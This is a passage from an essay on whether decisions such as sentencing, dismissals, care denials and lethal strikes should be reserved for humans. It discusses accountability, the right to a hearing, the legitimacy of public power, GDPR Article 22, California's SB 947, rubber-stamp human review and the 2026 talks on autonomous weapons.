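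The minister signed voluntarily and chose to deploy a weapon that she knew she could not fully predict. That is a reply to Sparrow, who could object that it is unjust to punish her for something she could not have prevented. Enforcement is a greater difficulty, because her promise means little unless a court can hold a powerful person to it years later. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects Sparrow's argument altogether and maintains that autonomous weapons are not morally problematic in principle.

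When applied to courts, the argument is weaker than it first appears. In many countries people cannot sue a judge over a wrong sentence. They can appeal, and sometimes the state compensates them, but neither remedy requires anyone to blame the judge. A state could offer the same remedies for the AI judge's mistakes. It would still need someone with the duty to investigate each mistake and the power to correct the system.

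### A hearing before a person

Suppose a court gives a defendant the right sentence but never lets him speak. Most people would say he has a complaint. Supporters of a right to a human decision build on this intuition, arguing that anyone facing a serious decision deserves a hearing, and that a hearing requires someone who can understand what the person says and be persuaded by it. If software cannot do this, then on this view an AI judge wrongs every defendant, including those it sentences correctly.

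The legal scholar Aziz Huq examined the possible justifications for a right to a human decision and found each inadequate. He would replace it with a right to a better decision, whether a human or a machine makes it, according to The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*. For machine predictions, that includes good calibration. For example, about one in ten defendants whom a system gives a 10% chance of reoffending should go on to reoffend.

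Human hearings are often short, which supports Huq's position. An official who reads a benefits appeal in five minutes has hardly listened to the claimant, while software could question the claimant for an hour and check each answer against the records. Some claimants would still prefer five minutes with a person, but others would choose the software because they expect the official to be prejudiced. This suggests that the person affected should have a right to a human hearing and be able to waive it.

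In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) propose an individual right to challenge an AI system's decision, modelled on due process, the legal principle that the state must treat people fairly before it takes something from them. If a person heard each challenge, most decisions could be quick and anyone who objected would still get a hearing. That would work well for a refused loan, but less well for a prison sentence, which the defendant may start serving before the appeal ends, or for fraud accusations like Michigan's, which some people may not have understood well enough to contest.

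Shany (2023) considers whether there should be a human right to a human decision, applying the criteria people have used to justify new human rights in the past, which are moral claims, analysis of the problem and broad political support. A right could gain wide political support while philosophers still disagreed about its moral basis.

### Who may use public power

The fourth argument is that the state may punish people only through officials whom the law appoints and the public can question and remove. An AI judge holds no office, so it has no authority to imprison anyone, even if it chooses the right sentence. Similarly, a passer-by who catches a burglar and locks him in a cellar for 14 months is a kidnapper, even if a court would have passed the same sentence, because only a court may imprison people.

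A parliament could give an AI system the authority to sentence defendants. Parliaments already set fixed speeding fines that a camera can trigger with little human judgement, and few people consider those fines illegitimate. However, members of parliament can read a fixed fine before they vote for it, but they could not check in advance how a trained model would sentence each future defendant, so they would have to rely on its track record. That may be enough for small fines, but with prison sentences the public would have to accept much more on trust.

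Public officials also usually have to give reasons for their decisions. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) examines what happens to that duty when officials use generative AI. A language model can write a convincing explanation for refusing a benefit, but that explanation may not be the reason anyone had for the refusal. An official who signs the explanation adopts it as her own only if she has read the evidence and agrees with the explanation.

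The argument is strongest for elections. A system that correctly predicted every citizen's vote could identify the winner without a ballot, but it could not replace the election, because the winner's authority comes from people having voted.

### How laws draw the line

Few laws forbid automation outright. Most forbid only decisions made without any person, or require that someone can intervene.

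| Law | Operative words | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law (GDPR), Article 22 | "a decision based solely on automated processing" | Forbids full automation of decisions with serious effects, with three exceptions |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | "effectively overseen by natural persons" | Requires oversight of high-risk systems and allows them to decide |
| EU AI Act, explanatory text on courts | "should not replace it" (the judge's power to decide) | States a principle that is not binding by itself |
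| California SB 947, on dismissals | "shall not rely solely" | Forbids dismissal by software alone and requires a person to corroborate |
| California SB 1120, on health insurance | "shall not deny, delay, or modify" | Forbids software to refuse care as medically unnecessary, but not to approve it |

Article 22 applies to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. A company may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes the article as a general ban with exceptions. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can count as the automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. A bank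 therefore cannot always avoid the ban by having an employee pass on the result.

The European Commission has proposed loosening the contract exception. At present, a company that could have had a person make the decision will struggle to show that automation was necessary. Under the proposal, the option of using a person would no longer count against the company. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, warned that automated decisions could become the default in employment and credit, with human intervention reduced to a formality.

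The member states' first draft appeared to drop the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). By May, the draft in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026) again described Article 22 as a right, which Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* also reported. That draft still let a company automate a decision that a human could have made. The governments agreed their negotiating position in October 2026, and talks will start once the European Parliament has settled its own, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. Until the EU adopts a change, the existing Article 22 applies.

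The EU AI Act treats software that helps judges research and interpret the law as high-risk. Developers must design it so that people can understand its limits, resist automation bias and override it, but nobody has to approve each output. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the Society for Computers and Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* (2026) reports that the EU adopted the AI part of its simplification package on 29 June. The new date for systems of this kind is 2 December 2027, as proposed in the draft described in Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*.

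### California's laws on dismissals and medical care

California's governor signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026. From July 2027 an employer may not discipline or dismiss anyone based on software alone. If the employer relies primarily on the software, a person must corroborate the decision, and the employer may not use the output if that person finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The employer must give a dismissed employee notice that software was the main basis for the decision, and the employee can ask for a description of the data.

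The new law is narrower than a bill the governor vetoed in 2025, which would also have applied to hiring, promotion and independent contractors, according to The National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026). The new law also doesn't define "primarily relies", according to The National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* (2026).

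In health care, the decision reserved for people is usually the denial of care. California's SB 1120, passed in 2024, allows only a doctor or another qualified professional to decide that care is not medically necessary. A 2025 Arizona law requires an insurer's medical director to review such denials personally. Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 requests and its software would approve 850. The insurer could approve those at once and have doctors examine the other 150. This protects patients from wrongful denials, the error that hurts them most, while a wrong approval mainly costs the insurer money.

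In September, California added another restriction, AB 1979, which bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*. Engadget's *California's new law bans companies from relying on AI to fire workers* reports that the state also prohibits lawyers from "fully handing over core legal work" to AI. Under both restrictions, professionals may still use AI for most of the work.

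### When the person only signs

A person who approves everything can satisfy many of these laws without deciding anything. AUSPUBLAW describes a Nevada plan for AI to draft rulings on unemployment benefits from hearing transcripts and documents. A human referee signs or revises each draft. The aim was to cut the time per ruling from three hours to five minutes.

That would raise a referee's output from two or three rulings in an eight-hour day to as many as 96. If 5% of the drafts were wrong, about five of the 96 would be, and the referee would have five minutes to find the mistake in each. Under the plan, a referee who agrees with a draft only has to sign it, but one who disagrees must rewrite the ruling, and the department then investigates the discrepancy. The investigation helps improve the system, but a busy referee has a reason to avoid triggering one.

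SB 947 has a similar weakness. The text of the law, as published in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), lets a manager back up the software with the same data the software used, although PYMNTS reports that the manager must use other evidence, such as performance reviews. Suppose a warehouse system recommends dismissing a worker who scanned 60% of her target. A manager who opens the scan log will find the same 60%, and the log may not show that her scanner was broken. An earlier version of the bill required the reviewer to investigate independently, which would probably have uncovered the fault.

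The penalty is $500 per violation, which may be less than a proper investigation costs. But public prosecutors can also seek punitive damages, and once they show that an employer used such software, the employer must prove that it complied. A company that dismisses hundreds of people this way would take a considerable risk.

Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* makes a related complaint that Article 22 gives no guidance on how to judge the quality of a human review. Lawmakers could require, at a minimum, that reviewers see the evidence as well as the system's answer, have enough time to read it, and face no penalty for disagreeing. Organisations could publish how often reviewers overrule the system and test them with seeded errors, as at the refund desk.

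A referee's signature addresses some of the four arguments better than others. It gives the public an official to question and hold responsible for the ruling, although it may be unfair to blame her for an error she could not have found in five minutes. It does not help a claimant who wanted someone to understand her situation or listen to her.

### Autonomous weapons in 2026

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving the strike. The person who activates it may not know exactly what it will hit, when or where, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). The laws of war already apply to these weapons, so armies must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions, but no treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons.

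In October 2026, 163 states voted at the UN for negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons, and five voted against: the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026). The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where decisions need consensus, so a few states can block what the majority wants.

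At their November meeting in Geneva, the convention's members gave an expert group two years to draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Campaigners had asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). Russia obstructed stricter limits and the United States did not support binding rules, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), a Ukrainian report that cites the Guardian. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief calling the outcome a "significant achievement", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity.

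The example of the perfect judge helps distinguish the two bans the ICRC wants. The first would cover weapons with unpredictable effects. In principle, a good enough record could exempt a weapon from this ban, although armies often never learn whether the people they killed were civilians. The second would cover weapons that directly target people, whatever their record.

Sparrow offers a justification for the second kind of ban in *Robots and Respect*, arguing that autonomous weapons fail to show respect for the enemy soldiers they kill, or even express disrespect for them. A reply with the same main title, *Robots and Respect* (2016), denies that autonomous weapons differ in this way from weapons armies already accept. An artillery crew that fires at map coordinates, for example, never sees the people it kills. The reply is persuasive about artillery, but a critic could agree with it and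 conclude that some accepted weapons are also wrong.

The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each target, so a commander's judgement in deciding where and when to activate a weapon may be enough. This requirement is looser than a rule that reserves the decision for people, and looser than the commitments on nuclear weapons described earlier.

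AI companies have also set their own limits. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that current models were not reliable enough, but that such weapons might prove critical to national defence. By the test at the start of this section, his objection is a doubt about reliability. The government ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the company went to court. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon, announced the same month, bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control, so the limit would change if the policy did.

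### What a reserved decision can cost

Keeping a decision for people does harm if an AI system would make it better, just as a long observation period does. Suppose human judges get 5% of 100,000 sentences a year wrong. Replacing them with an AI that almost never made mistakes would spare almost all of those 5,000 people a wrong sentence. Anyone who wants to keep human judges has to be able to tell those people what they gain in return.

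As a compromise, the AI judge could propose each sentence and a human judge could confirm or change it. Since every proposal is correct, any real change makes the sentence worse. If judges changed 2% of them, there would be 2,000 wrong sentences a year, all caused by having a person decide. That is still 3,000 fewer than with human judges alone. With a real system, some of the changes would correct mistakes, so having a person decide would add fewer wrong sentences on balance, and might add none.

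The same objection applies to weapons, but autonomy can also change the number of decisions. Suppose 100 strikes approved by people kill 10 civilians, and 100 autonomous strikes kill 5. If the army launches 300 strikes instead of 100 because autonomous weapons are cheap and quick, civilian deaths rise from 10 to 15. According to Anews, the UN's human rights office also warned that armed groups and criminals could obtain weapons that target people. A ban could therefore save lives even if autonomous strikes killed fewer civilians on average, as long as enough countries obeyed it.

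Human decisions can also become a luxury. Levesque (2024) calls this "analog privilege" and examines it in legal services and content moderation, where software handles most people and the well-off or well-connected get human attention. A right to human review could have the same result if people have to request it. If 40% of wealthy applicants and 5% of poor ones requested review of a refused loan, errors would be corrected far more often for the wealthy. Having a person review every refusal would avoid this but cost more.

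### Never, or not yet?

The four arguments lead to different kinds of "never".

| Argument | What would let a machine decide | Can the person affected waive it? |
|---|---|---|
| Human understanding | Nothing, for Weizenbaum | No |
| Someone to answer | A law that names who answers for errors and can correct them | No, because errors may also harm others |
| A hearing | Consent, or a prompt challenge before a person | Yes |
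| Public power | A law that the public can repeal | No |

Weizenbaum thought people should never hand these decisions to machines, because a machine's decisions would always rest on a basis that no human being should be willing to accept. A defendant's consent would not change that. Solove and Matsumi's position is closer to "not yet". Sparrow's argument would also be much weaker if a legal system found a fair way to assign responsibility, which would require new law more than better software.

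The GDPR already lets a person partly give up the hearing, because explicit consent is one of the exceptions in Article 22. But consent means little if the only alternative is to go without a loan or a job. A defendant could reasonably be allowed to choose between the AI judge and a human one, as long as choosing the human did not mean waiting an extra year in prison for trial.

A parliament could let an AI judge sentence burglars, just as it lets cameras trigger speeding fines, but it could not hand over the decision to take that power back, because the AI judge's authority would depend on the public's ability to withdraw it. The public must also be able to withdraw it in practice. If a country let an AI judge pass every sentence for 30 years, most of the human judges who had ever passed one would have retired, and parliament might repeal the law and have no one ready to replace the AI judge.
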